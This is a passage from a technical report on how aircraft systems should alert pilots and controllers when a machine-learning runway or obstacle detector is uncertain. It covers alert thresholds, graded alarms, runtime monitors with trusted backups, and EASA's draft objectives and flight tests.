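The software should also remove the position or box that it has flagged as unreliable. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATII.119 General* (2022) has a similar requirement for radio altimeters that rely on monitoring. When the monitor detects a failure, the displayed height must disappear or be obscured, at least below 100 feet.

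The authorities haven't agreed that lost guidance should trigger a warning, although EASA has demanded one on some projects. A caution could be enough, since crews practise go-arounds and a caution also comes with a sound. False warnings are the greater worry because each could cause an unnecessary go-around. Existing standards do tolerate some go-arounds caused by the equipment, and EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATII.101 Applicability* (2022) allows up to 5% of approaches to end in a go-around below 500 feet because of the approach system's performance or reliability.

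The limit on losing an automatic landing system is much tighter. For a fail-passive system, which disengages safely and leaves the pilot to take over, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows failures to cause the loss of automatic landing below decision height at most once in 1,000 approaches. The example budget for the runway detector is one false alert per 1,000 approaches. If those alerts were spread evenly over the 90 seconds, about a fifth would come below a decision height of 200 feet, and they alone would use about a fifth of the limit. A designer who can't keep to such a limit needs a better monitor, because ranking the alerts lower would only make true ones easier to miss.

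An alert about a possible obstacle at 30% confidence is a hazard alert, and its rank should depend on what the crew must do if the obstacle is real. At 3 nautical miles, the crew has time to look for it and ask the tower, so a caution fits. Near the ground, the only safe response may be a go-around, which calls for a warning. The FAA's guidance covers cautions that can develop into time-critical warnings, such as those about terrain, and recommends that the two match in presentation.

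If the alert is only an advisory, the crew might read it too late, because advisories normally make no sound. The model is more likely wrong than right, but if its 30% estimate is accurate, 3 in 10 such alerts are true, which is a high share for a hazard that could destroy the aircraft.

The better objection is that the 30% may be wrong. Suppose the developers calibrated the model on images in which 1 runway in 10 had an obstacle, but in service only 1 in 100,000 does. A score of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43, and the odds before looking at the image were 0.11, so the image multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 3.9. Multiplying the in-service odds by 3.9 gives a probability of about 1 in 26,000, or 0.004%. If missing an obstacle were 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary go-around, the threshold would be 0.01%, and the system should not issue an alert. The correction determines whether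 there is an alert, but it doesn't change the rank of an alert that passes the threshold.

When an out-of-distribution flag accompanies a correct output, the software can't establish that the output is correct unless another source confirms it. If satellite navigation and the instrument guidance agree with the camera, it is reasonable not to alert the crew. The software could still record the flag for engineers or show it as a status message, the FAA's term for an indication that requires neither an alert nor a response. If the camera is the only guidance, the flag should have the same rank as high uncertainty from the detector, because the developer's tests provide little evidence about performance on images like this one. At 200 feet, the crew would then receive a warning and go around from a good approach.

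A designer who wants to show the flag without an alert also has to keep it off the primary flight display, because any indication of an abnormal system condition on that display counts as part of the alerting function.

### False alert or nuisance alert?

If the out-of-distribution flag reaches the crew as an alert while the output is correct, it is a nuisance alert under the FAA's definitions, because the input was unfamiliar and nothing in the alerting system failed. This classification seems right as long as the message reports only what the monitor detected. A message that the runway position is wrong would be untrue even if the monitor worked correctly.

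The opposing view is that the alert is false if the monitor's purpose is to identify wrong outputs and it rejects a correct one. The FAA defines a failure as an event after which a component "can no longer function as intended", and this includes malfunctions such as rejecting a correct output. The crew would probably agree that the alert is false, since they would hear that the camera was unreliable and then see the box exactly on the runway. Calling the alert a nuisance also makes it easy for a developer to accept a weak monitor because it met its specification.

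This view is weak because it treats every statistical error as a malfunction. A monitor designed to have a 1% false-alarm rate would then malfunction on 1 good frame in 100 even when it was working as designed. The rule requires a way to suppress the sound or light when a failure of the alerting function causes an alert that interferes with flying. It also requires a design that prevents inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. The second requirement is the relevant one here, because letting pilots silence the alert wouldn't improve the monitor.

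Under either label, the alert should count against the permitted false-alert rate, because it interrupts the crew just the same. The alert can also lead them to stop using a camera that works. EASA's landing requirements address a similar danger by requiring that a faulty head-up guidance display not lead a pilot to disconnect a working autopilot and follow the display instead.

### Inhibiting alerts by phase of flight

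Inhibiting an alert means preventing it from appearing. The FAA's guidance recommends this when an alert could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response, when it provides unnecessary information, or when the system can combine several alerts into one. The system should therefore inhibit alerts about the runway detector until the approach, or until the crew has to decide whether to plan an approach that needs the camera.

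Ranking alerts is harder at the end of the approach. A fail-operational landing system can complete the landing after one failure, and it has an alert height below which the crew continues the landing despite a first failure. EASA allows the system to inhibit failure warnings below that height if the automatic landing can continue, the crew has nothing specific to do, and the information is available to flight and maintenance crews afterwards. When pilots reach alert height, they must also be able to check easily what the system can still do.

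When a runway camera backs up a working landing system, an alert at 100 feet that its output was uncertain would only distract the pilot, so it could be inhibited. If the camera were the only guidance, the same uncertainty score at the same height would require a warning, so inhibiting alerts based on height alone would be dangerous. The logic must also check which other guidance sources are working, and a fault in that logic could suppress an alert that the crew needs. The FAA's guidance therefore recommends that designers document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts don't reduce safety.

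Crews can also inhibit alerts themselves when they expect a condition that the system can't recognise. For example, a crew might inhibit an alert before approaching a snow-covered runway if the detector was never trained on such runways. The display must show clearly that the alert is off, and the crew should no longer rely on the camera for guidance.

### Merging alerts that share a cause

A bank of fog could trigger several monitors at once. The image monitor might detect too little contrast, the monitor on internal values might reject the detections, and the check on the runway's corners might fail. A runway obstacle detector using the same camera might also report a fault. If each had its own alert, the crew would get four messages about one event.

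Even in older equipment, one fault can trigger several alerts. ManualsHive's *AUTOFLIGHT, CAT I*, from a manual for the Saab 340B, describes one case. If the radio signals from a landing system on the ground are interrupted, red flags replace the flight director's command bar and the indications for lateral and vertical guidance. One outage can therefore produce three flags, while the mode display stays green. EASA's newer *CS AWO.A.ALS.110 Controls, indicators and alerts* (2022) allows a single failure indication to cover both the lateral and vertical axes.

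The FAA's guidance describes two ways to merge messages. An umbrella message replaces several that have a common cause. For example, "engine shutdown" can replace separate messages about the generator, hydraulic pump and air supply that the engine drives. A collector message replaces related messages that don't share a cause, such as those for several open doors. It is also useful when a combination of faults requires a different procedure from the ones for each fault alone.

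In the fog case, one umbrella message such as "runway camera unreliable" would be better than four separate ones. The crew's response is the same whichever monitor reacted, and four messages could look like four independent failures. Four spoken phrases of 2 seconds each would also take 8 seconds, during which the aircraft would descend about 85 feet.

Merging alerts can hide a fault if the software wrongly attributes them to a single cause. For example, fog could trigger the image monitor just as the camera's mount slipped, and the crew would learn only that the camera was unreliable. This matters little if both problems call for the same response, but it matters more if the message disappears when the fog clears. The system should therefore keep the alert until every condition under it has ended. It should also issue another alert if a new fault changes what the crew must do, even if they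 have already acknowledged the first message.

A collector message is the better choice if the camera and the instrument guidance fail separately. The crew can continue after losing either one, but has to go around after losing both if the runway isn't in sight. The combined alert therefore needs a higher rank than an alert for either loss alone. A rule that gave it the highest rank among its parts would rank it too low.

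A shared cause can also disable a backup along with the primary system. EASA requires special precautions in fail-operational landing systems to keep redundant subsystems from disengaging or giving failure warnings simultaneously. Two cameras with identical detectors might meet this requirement if a lens broke or a computer failed, but fog could trip the monitors on both within the same second. Merging the two alerts into one message would spare the crew a duplicate, but they would still lose both cameras in the weather the cameras were installed to handle.

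## How to display uncertainty to a pilot or controller

An alert's rank determines how strongly it interrupts the operator, who must then understand what it means. A system can show a model's uncertainty in six main forms, and each requires the operator to know something the display doesn't show.

| Form | Example | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Single on-off alert | "Camera unreliable" | How often the alert is true in these conditions, and what to do |
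| Graded likelihood alarm | "Runway position possibly wrong" or "runway position wrong" | How often each grade is true, and the response to each |
| Number | "Confidence 62%" | What is 62% likely, whether the figure is calibrated, and at what value to act |
| Visual region | An ellipse around each runway corner | How often the true position lies inside |
| Status flag | "Image outside training conditions" | That the output may still be right |
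| Removal of the output | The runway box disappears | That the system has withdrawn the box, which doesn't mean there is no runway |

Uncertainty regions on a display are easy to misread. If a display draws a 95% ellipse around each of the runway's four corners and the errors are independent, all four true corners lie inside their ellipses in only 81% of images.

A controller could make a more serious mistake with widened tracks by waiting for the bands to touch before acting. Suppose two aircraft will pass side by side, and the required separation is 5 nautical miles. Each predicted sideways position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 miles. If the predictions are 10 miles apart, there is a gap of about 2 miles between the two 95% bands, but the aircraft still have a 4% chance of passing less than 5 miles apart. At 7 miles the bands barely overlap,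 and the chance is 24%. A controller who waited for the bands to touch would therefore often act late, so the display should also show the probability of a conflict or alert on it.

Removing an uncertain output works better for guidance than for traffic. Removing a runway box keeps the pilot from following it, but removing a traffic symbol makes it look as if no aircraft is there. The display should instead keep the traffic symbol and mark it as uncertain. When it removes a runway box, it should show a message in its place, because a blank could also mean that the detector found no runway.

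### Experiments with graded alarms

The levels of a likelihood alarm show how likely the condition is, whereas the levels of a detect-and-avoid alert mostly show how soon the aircraft will be too close. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers found that people could use the likelihood in their decisions, and that doing so didn't necessarily take more of their attention. However, the study had only four participants, and likelihood alarms did better than on-off alarms only under high workload.

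Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. The participants calculated and ordered supplies while an alarm system checked 100 containers of product, one every 8 seconds. Some participants had an on-off alarm with a red light. The others had a graded alarm, with an amber light for "possibly" faulty and a red light for faulty. Both systems gave 68 alerts. The graded system split them into 52 amber and 16 red, and 14 of the red alerts were true. Some participants in each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

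| Alert | Repaired, when no check was available | Checked first, when a check was available | Repaired without checking, when a check was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | 67–70% | 92% | 1% |
| Graded, amber | 31% | 92% | 1% |
| Graded, red | 99% | 37% | 63% |

People with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions than people with the on-off alarm when the picture was unavailable. When it was available, both groups made equally few, but the graded-alarm group still completed more orders. At the reported rates, people in the graded-alarm group opened about 54 pictures each, compared with 63 in the on-off group.

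People also trusted the graded system more, although both systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people don't count a "possibly" alert as an error when it turns out to be false.

Checking was unusually easy in this experiment, and faults were far more common than hazards are in aviation. Wiczorek and Manzey also cite a less favourable result from a 2007 air traffic experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, which suggests that extra false alerts may slow responses to graded alerts more than to on-off ones. Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that the 2007 experiment was a fair test, because its alerts were graded by the distance between aircraft instead of by likelihood.

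### Experiments with numbers and pictures

Recent research on showing uncertainty comes mostly from outside aviation, and the results are mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that expert users felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance made no significant difference. Earlier studies of other displays had found the opposite. Lower confidence may be appropriate if the forecast is poor, so this result alone doesn't count against showing uncertainty. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) explains that readers may take uncertainty on a map as a sign of honesty or unreliability.

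Researchers are still studying how much pilots need to know about an AI system. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes an autumn 2025 simulator study of this question, with 21 commercial pilots.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an older experiment that comes closest to the runway detector. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, and the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to icing if it wasn't working.

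This is good evidence that showing changes in confidence can help pilots who have time to see the result of an action and correct it. But the experiment compared the display against a fixed reliability figure, so it doesn't show whether the display is better than an alert triggered at a well-chosen threshold.

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment in which 12 airline pilots at a simulated ground station chose diversion airports under time pressure. Each pilot handled six scenarios of six aircraft. Software recommended an airport and, depending on the scenario, showed no explanation, the percentage chance of landing there on the first attempt, or that percentage with reasons. The highest available chance was 80–100% for half the aircraft and 40–65% for the rest.

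| What the pilot saw | Checked the data behind the recommendation | Looked at other airports |
|---|---|---|
| No percentage | 61–65% | 73–74% |
| High chance of landing | 28–34% | 37–38% |
| Low chance of landing | 41–44% | 76–78% |

The pilots saved effort when the percentage was high and looked for alternatives when it was low, which is how a graded display should work. Adding reasons hardly changed how often they checked, although their trust was highest when reasons were given. The paper concludes that explanations made pilots more likely to accept the recommended airport, but the effect was not statistically significant in its own test.

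### The case for grading, and its limits

A designer who chooses an on-off alert sets one threshold for every crew. Grades leave part of that choice to the operator. The argument for them has four premises:

1. The operator has relevant information that the system lacks.
2. Each grade is true about as often as the operator believes.
3. The operator has time to combine the grade with the other information.
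4. The operator does something useful with the low grade.

If the premises hold, the benefit can be large. Suppose the crew should act whenever the chance of a detector error is above 1%, and the system alerts at that level. The chance is 40% in 1 of every 13 alerts and 2% in the rest, so it averages about 5%. The pilot then glimpses what look like runway lights through the haze, inside the detector's box. This is 20 times as likely if the box is right as if it is wrong.

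This evidence lowers a 2% chance of error to 0.1% and a 40% chance to 3.2%. A pilot who knew the alert's grade would dismiss the first alert and act on the second. With an on-off alert, the pilot knows only the 5% average, which falls to 0.3%, and would dismiss both. The benefit of a graded alert depends on the pilot having information that the software lacks. If the evidence were a satellite navigation position, the software could combine it with the camera's output and give a better on-off alert.

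Grades that are accurate in testing can be badly wrong in service. The red alarms in the chemical plant were true 88% of the time, and people who couldn't check them acted on nearly all of them. If the odds of a fault fell to a hundredth of their original value and the alarm's thresholds stayed the same, only about 6.5% of red alarms would be true. A crew trained to treat the high grade as almost certain would then break off many good approaches.

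A grade that is too reassuring is also dangerous, because it discourages the checks that could expose the mistake. The NASA pilots checked the data about half as often when they saw a high chance of landing as when they saw no percentage. If the software had wrongly given a poor airport a 90% chance, fewer pilots would probably have noticed, though the experiment didn't test this.

Time pressure also limits how finely a display can grade uncertainty. The NASA pilots could use percentages while comparing airports, but a pilot at 200 feet has far less time. Storath (2022) reports preliminary feedback from pilots who refused to calibrate their trust in a system during an emergency and demanded guaranteed trustworthiness. They preferred unobtrusive support to ranked options at the time of decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) similarly links inappropriate reliance to systems that give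 a finished recommendation without supporting the rest of the decision process.

*ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper by the European and international pilots' associations, calls for "calibrated trust". According to African Pilot (2026), the associations want pilots to understand how reliable AI-generated options are and when they may fail. This is compatible with what Storath found, because pilots can learn these limits in training or while planning an approach. The designer should have chosen the alert threshold before the aircraft is near the ground.

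The low grade can also become useless if operators always ignore it. In the earlier example of an invented month of flying, the low grade would cover the 1,000 alerts that each had a 0.2% chance of being true. A crew that ignored them would miss the same two errors as with a single high threshold and still get all 1,000 messages.

People in the chemical plant left 69% of amber alerts unanswered when they couldn't check them, but checked 92% when they could. Designers should therefore include a low-grade alert such as amber only if it comes with a quick, useful check.

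### What the message should say

A pilot who sees "Confidence 62%" is reading one of the system's internal values and can't tell from the label what it measures. It could be the probability that the image contains a runway, that the box drawn around the runway fits closely, or that the aircraft's calculated position is safe to follow. The pilot also has to remember whether 62% is high enough, and the figure might change ten times a second unless the software smooths it.

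"Runway not confirmed" is better because it states the consequence, that the crew shouldn't rely on the detected runway. But a crew might take it to mean that air traffic control hasn't confirmed which runway to use, or that the aircraft is lined up with the wrong one. "Camera guidance unreliable" avoids this by naming the system at fault. Designers would still have to test the phrase with crews under realistic workload.

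An instruction such as "go around" saves the pilot another step, but it is appropriate only if the crew can't safely continue by other means. If the pilot can see the runway, the system should report the camera's failure and leave the decision to the pilot.

Percentages need equally careful wording. The NASA software might give a 55% chance of completing the approach and landing. The other 45% is the chance of a go-around, but a pilot could easily mistake it for the chance of an accident. Displaying "45% chance of a go-around" would be clearer.

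Graded messages have a similar problem. A message such as "Runway position possibly wrong" can never be proved false, which may protect the crew's trust in the monitor but also makes a poor monitor harder to recognise. The chemical plant's amber and red lights would also mislead pilots, because those colours represent urgency in a cockpit, so the words would have to convey likelihood instead.

### What EASA asks designers to explain

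EASA's 2024 concept paper has ten objectives for "operational explainability", which means giving users understandable information about how a system reached its results. EASA sees a need for special explanations once a system assists with decisions, but not when it only enhances information the user already gets, as a better traffic display does. A detector that recommends a go-around would therefore need a special explanation, while one that only draws a box may not.

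The designer has to decide what explanation each relevant output needs. The explanation must be valid, clear and unambiguous, and it must help the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that it could cover:

- the system's goal
- the assumptions and context of its training
- its usual reasoning
- the circumstances it took into account
- any trade-offs it made
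- the sources of its data

The right amount of detail depends on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. EASA wants concise explanations when time is short and allows fuller ones when workload is low. Users should be able to request more detail and, if the system can be customised, choose how much they get.

When to inform the operator depends on how the system's output affects the operation. For example, if a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear affects the aircraft's performance. EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation and allows it to come afterwards. EASA also counts what users learn in training as a form of explainability, which it calls "latent explainability".

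The last two objectives are the most relevant to uncertainty alerts. The first requires training and instructions to include procedures for handling the results of monitoring the operational design domain and the confidence in the output. The second requires users to be informed of unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. Neither objective requires a confidence score on the display or specifies a threshold or form of alert.

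The concept paper is not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) has since put a third issue out for comment, with a deadline of August 12, 2026. The comment period on its separate proposal for formal rules closed in March, according to AVweb.

The requirement for procedures is a reason not to show the crew a percentage. An on-off alert needs a procedure for one condition, but a percentage needs one for each range of values. If the manual requires the crew to stop using the camera below 70%, the software could apply that threshold and alert the crew instead.

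## Alerting the operator or switching the function off: what assurance work proposes

Software that can apply a threshold can also act on the result. The designer can choose among three responses for when a monitor flags the runway detector. The software can discard the frame without telling anyone (internal rejection), stop using the detector and hand the task to a simpler function (automatic reversion), or alert the crew and leave the decision to them. An alert is the best choice only if the crew has a better option than the software has, and enough time to take it.

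### The runway detector at 600 and 100 feet

The table assumes a descent rate of 10.6 feet per second, a delay of 0.8 seconds from the 8-of-10 filter, and another 5 seconds for the pilot to respond.

| | Failure at 600 feet | Failure at 100 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the ground | 57 s | 9.4 s |
| Height when the alert appears | 592 feet | 92 feet |
| Height when the pilot starts to respond | 539 feet | 39 feet |
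| Time left at that point | 51 s | 3.6 s |

After a failure at 600 feet, the pilot has time to compare the camera with the instruments, look for the runway and still go around, but at 100 feet the pilot has time for only one action and can't check whether the alert is true. If an autopilot is following the camera, software could start a go-around 53 feet higher than the pilot could. A pilot who is ready to go around might respond in 2 seconds, but software would still start the go-around 21 feet higher.

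A faster response isn't always better, because a pilot who can see the runway at 100 feet has better information than the software. In that case, an automatic go-around would break off a good landing, and it could surprise the crew or take the aircraft towards other traffic. One solution is to ask for the pilot's judgement earlier. The crew could confirm at 200 feet that the runway is in sight, and the software would then leave the landing to them.

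The next table applies this reasoning to six cases.

| Situation | What the software does | What the crew gets |
|---|---|---|
| 600 feet, instrument guidance working, flags for half a second | Discards the frames | Nothing |
| 600 feet, instrument guidance working, flags continue | Stops using the camera | Advisory that the camera is unavailable |
| 600 feet, camera is the only guidance, flags continue | Removes the runway box | Immediate alert to find the runway by eye or go around |
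| 100 feet, other guidance good enough to land with | Switches to it | Nothing until after landing |
| 100 feet, autopilot has only the camera | Starts a go-around | Alert at the same moment |
| 100 feet, pilot landing by sight | Removes the runway box | Nothing more |

Internal rejection suits brief faults that require no action from the crew. The software can bridge a short gap by projecting the last accepted position forward. If its estimate of vertical speed is off by 0.5 metres per second, the projected height is off by 25 centimetres after half a second and by 10 metres after 20 seconds. A rejection can therefore go unreported to the crew only while the error stays within what the operation can tolerate.

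Even when other guidance is working, a long hidden rejection would leave the crew counting on a backup that they don't have.

Automatic reversion suits faults that leave too little time for a person to respond, if a trustworthy alternative is available at that moment. An alert is better when the crew can see or decide something that the software can't, such as whether to use another runway. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It would be unrealistic to expect a pilot to diagnose a neural network after an alert at 100 feet.

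### Monitor, switch and trusted backup

ASTM F3269, a standard practice from the standards body ASTM, sets out a general design for automatic reversion, called runtime assurance. It covers unmanned aircraft with functions too complex for engineers to verify fully before flight. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describe how it works:

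1. A complex function, such as a neural network, computes an output that the design treats as untrusted, even when its inputs are sound.
2. A monitor, written as conventional software and certified separately, checks the function's behaviour throughout the flight.
3. A switch passes the function's output to the rest of the aircraft while the monitor accepts it.
4. When the monitor rejects the function, the switch connects a trusted backup, which may be able to do less.

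This design lets engineers concentrate their proof on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are simpler than the network. But the aircraft will still follow any wrong output that the monitor misses. If the detector has a lasting failure on 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of these failures, the aircraft would follow a wrong output on 1 approach in 10,000, even with a perfect backup. The monitor on internal values that Dario and colleagues tested caught only a fifth of wrong frames, so even a perfect backup would leave four-fifths of them in use.

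The case for switching to a backup also depends on the backup's error rate. At a detector error rate of 1%, the detector is wrong on about 2.4% of the frames this monitor flags and 0.88% of the frames it accepts. Suppose a backup provides the same kind of position, its errors do the same harm, and its error rate doesn't depend on the flag. Switching on flagged frames then produces fewer errors than using either source alone only if the backup's error rate is between 0.88% and 2.4%. If the backup is wrong 0.5% of the time, the software should use it on every frame and doesn't need the detector, but at 5% the software should never switch to it.

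A stronger monitor would widen that range. The design also makes more sense when the backup is much safer but does less. A go-around, for example, avoids a landing based on a wrong position, but it doesn't get the aircraft onto the ground. Each false switch then aborts a landing, so the designer needs to limit false switches as well as false alerts.

He and Schumann, at NASA's Ames Research Center, applied the pattern to a network that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline while it taxis. The network uses the image from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then steers. All the tests took place in a flight simulator.

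Their monitor reads its signals once a second and checks them against rules about the image, the network and the aircraft's movement. One rule limits operation to between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., because the network had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. and failed when the aircraft cast an afternoon shadow on the runway. Another rule checks the aircraft's movement rather than the network's certainty. If the aircraft is already near the right edge of the runway, it must not keep pointing further right for more than, for example, 10 seconds.

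The flags go to the switch, not to a person. The switch can first try a second network trained for the same task. The first network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens. The second was less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt, so the switch selects it when the monitor detects dirt in those places. If neither network meets the requirements, the switch selects the trusted fallback. It can make the change gradually to avoid jolting the steering.

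The monitor tolerates short, infrequent violations, since reacting to each one would cause too many false alarms. Another rule limits how often the system may switch back and forth. These rules serve the same purpose as persistence filters and hysteresis in alerting. He and Schumann report no hit rate or false-alarm rate for the monitor, so the study shows how to build such a system but not how much safer it is. Errors are also easier to recover from during taxiing, because an aircraft on the ground can slow down or stop.

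ASTM F3269 leaves the designer to set the switching threshold, which is the most difficult number to choose. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, point out that the 2021 version gives only generic guidance on thresholds and doesn't prescribe when or how the system must switch. They add that the standard doesn't explain how the design fits the development assurance levels of ordinary certification, which determine how rigorously engineers must develop each part.

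Some assurance work suggests setting warning boundaries that allow for the time a human operator needs. Suppose an aircraft is drifting off its path at 2 metres per second and the software switches the function off at 20 metres. To give the pilot 5 seconds before the switch-off, the warning has to come at 10 metres. If the normal error of the path estimate is close to 10 metres, there is no room for a useful warning, and the designer has to rely on the switch-off.

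### EASA's objectives on confidence and monitoring

Five objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper directly concern uncertainty signals. They apply to the applicant, the company seeking approval for a system.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the model's output, based on measurements or on quantified uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | A monitor that checks whether inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution |
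| EXP-06 | A monitor that checks whether outputs are within specified performance boundaries |
| EXP-07 | A monitor that checks whether confidence in the outputs is within the specified level |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of the three monitors |

For the runway detector, a predicted spread around each corner could serve as the confidence indication, and a limit on that spread as the confidence monitor. Checks on distance, descent path and brightness would cover the range of the inputs. Checking their distribution takes longer, because a single dim image can be normal and only a series of images can reveal an abnormal pattern, such as a month of mostly dim ones.

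The performance monitor is the hardest to build because it has no correct runway position to compare with. It can't measure the detector's error directly, so it has to use a weaker check, such as whether the calculated position jumps further between frames than an aircraft can fly.

None of the five objectives sets a threshold, a permitted rate of false or missed alerts, or a maximum delay, or specifies who or what should receive a flag. They are in the part of the paper on explainability for developers and investigators, not the part on human factors. EASA describes the monitoring results as a "possible contributor" to what users are told, and wants the confidence indication included in explanations "as needed". A system that sent every flag to a switch and a recorder could apparently meet all five objectives without alerting a pilot.

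Some of this freedom is sensible, because the right threshold depends on the operation and on what else is working. But two applicants could both meet the objectives even if one's monitor gave false alerts on 1 approach in 10 and the other's on 1 in 10,000. For flight crews, the alerting rule and its guidance cover some of what the objectives leave open. A separate objective requires that users learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act, though after a successful reversion the condition might no longer be unsafe.

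Controllers have less protection. EASA notes that the European air traffic management regulation does not require equipment design to include human factors. EASA instead refers developers to existing assessment methods.

The recording objective may be the most useful of the five for setting an alert threshold. A related objective, EXP-09, requires enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA lists three uses for the data: safety monitoring by the organisation that uses the system, continuous assessment by the applicant, and accident investigation. The records should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, as well as longer-term trends.

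An airline could therefore run a monitor with its crew alerts disabled and count the alerts it would have given. In 15 days, a fleet that makes 200 approaches a day could complete the 3,000-approach test for a limit of one false alert per 1,000 approaches, though the result would cover only the weather and light of those days. Missed errors occur in frames that the monitor accepts, so engineers would also have to record those frames and compare the detector's positions with an accurate record of the flight path.

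### A flight test over a landing site

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built and flew a monitor based on EASA's objectives. Their example is an air taxi that must not land while anyone is standing on the landing site. They mounted a downward-facing camera on a small unmanned aircraft and used a neural network to find people in the images, with mannequins standing in for the people. In October 2022, the team made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images.

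One monitor checked the aircraft's height, speed, camera angle and position against the design domain, which covered heights of 20 to 50 metres above the ground, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts up to 10 degrees. A second monitor checked each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges. Software called a safety switch treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the frame.

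The researchers labelled 587 randomly chosen images and compared the network's results for all conditions with those inside the design domain.

| | All labelled images | Images within the design domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins found | 51% | 87% |

The improvement is large, partly because half the flights deliberately broke at least one of the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Ordinary operations would produce fewer images outside the limits, so the monitor would improve the overall figures less. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins in images inside the domain, which the check on flight conditions does not flag.

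For the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The measure of edges, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed at or below 0.01 in the blurred images and at or above 0.1 in the others. The other three properties hardly changed. Dario and colleagues used the same four properties, but their monitor didn't react to medium frosted blur. So if a monitor detects one kind of blur, that is only weak evidence that it will detect another.

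The flags went to a ground operator watching the camera's results. A different operator supervised the flight from a separate ground station, and the monitors were not connected to the autopilot. The test therefore shows that the monitors could run on board and label images in flight, but not how a pilot would respond or whether an automatic reversion would work.

For an actual air taxi, Torens and colleagues propose a warning light that comes on when the monitor rejects images, with a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot would always see the camera image and could decide to abort. The count has the same weakness as a confidence percentage, because the pilot has to know how many rejections are too many. At 15 frames a second, a count of 45 could mean that the monitor rejected a tenth of the frames throughout the 30 seconds or every frame in the last 3 seconds.

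The height limit would also make the monitor reject the detector near the end of every landing, even if nothing was wrong, because every landing ends below 20 metres. Designers would have to either train the network for lower heights, or finish the check for people before the aircraft descends below 20 metres and accept that someone could walk onto the site afterwards.

If the monitor rejects the detector, the researchers propose disabling the automatic landing and handing control to a human pilot. Because the pilot is then the backup, switching off the function also serves as an alert, and it works only if the pilot has time to take over. An air taxi may be able to provide that time by hovering while the pilot looks at the site, which an aeroplane at 100 feet can't do.

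The researchers also ask whether the network should be allowed back into use after a rejection. Excluding it for the rest of the flight, as Airbus's revised software does with a faulty air data unit, prevents repeated switching. Allowing it back keeps it available but requires evidence that the fault has gone, and a few accepted frames may not be enough.

### The 2021 landing-guidance report

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system similar to the runway detector. The Swiss company Daedalean developed the system and studied it with the FAA. It used a forward-facing camera to guide small aircraft to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. In March 2021, the team flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present.

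The system gave the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the planned descent path, with an uncertainty and a validity flag for every output. A separate subsystem checked for out-of-distribution images. The system overview lists these flags as outputs but does not assign them to a pilot or an autopilot. The project considered both pilot assistance and full autonomy. A pilot could respond to a flag by looking outside, but an autonomous aircraft would need software to act on it.

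The safety analysis included fault trees for guidance that is lost or wrong without indication. This supports marking an output as invalid, since guidance that visibly disappears is usually less dangerous than guidance that is wrong but looks normal. It doesn't show that every invalid output should trigger an alert.

One aim was to test whether the camera could serve as a backup when satellite navigation is jammed or unavailable. A pilot alerted about the camera could not then switch to satellite navigation, but could still land by sight because of the restriction to good visibility.

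### What the rules require so far

EASA's concept paper is not binding in itself, but it can still affect individual certification projects. EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to such projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design that the ordinary rules don't cover.

Formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to requirements in the EU's AI Act. Its specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation are detailed but generic. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the regulations for each part of aviation. The second proposal matters more for alerts because those regulations include the existing rules for aircraft and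 air traffic services. When EASA summarised its recent work for a conference in September 2026, it listed the first proposal but not the second.

EASA released the proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, and the consultation has closed. The proposed issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. If nobody is present to receive an alert, the designer has to provide an automatic response.

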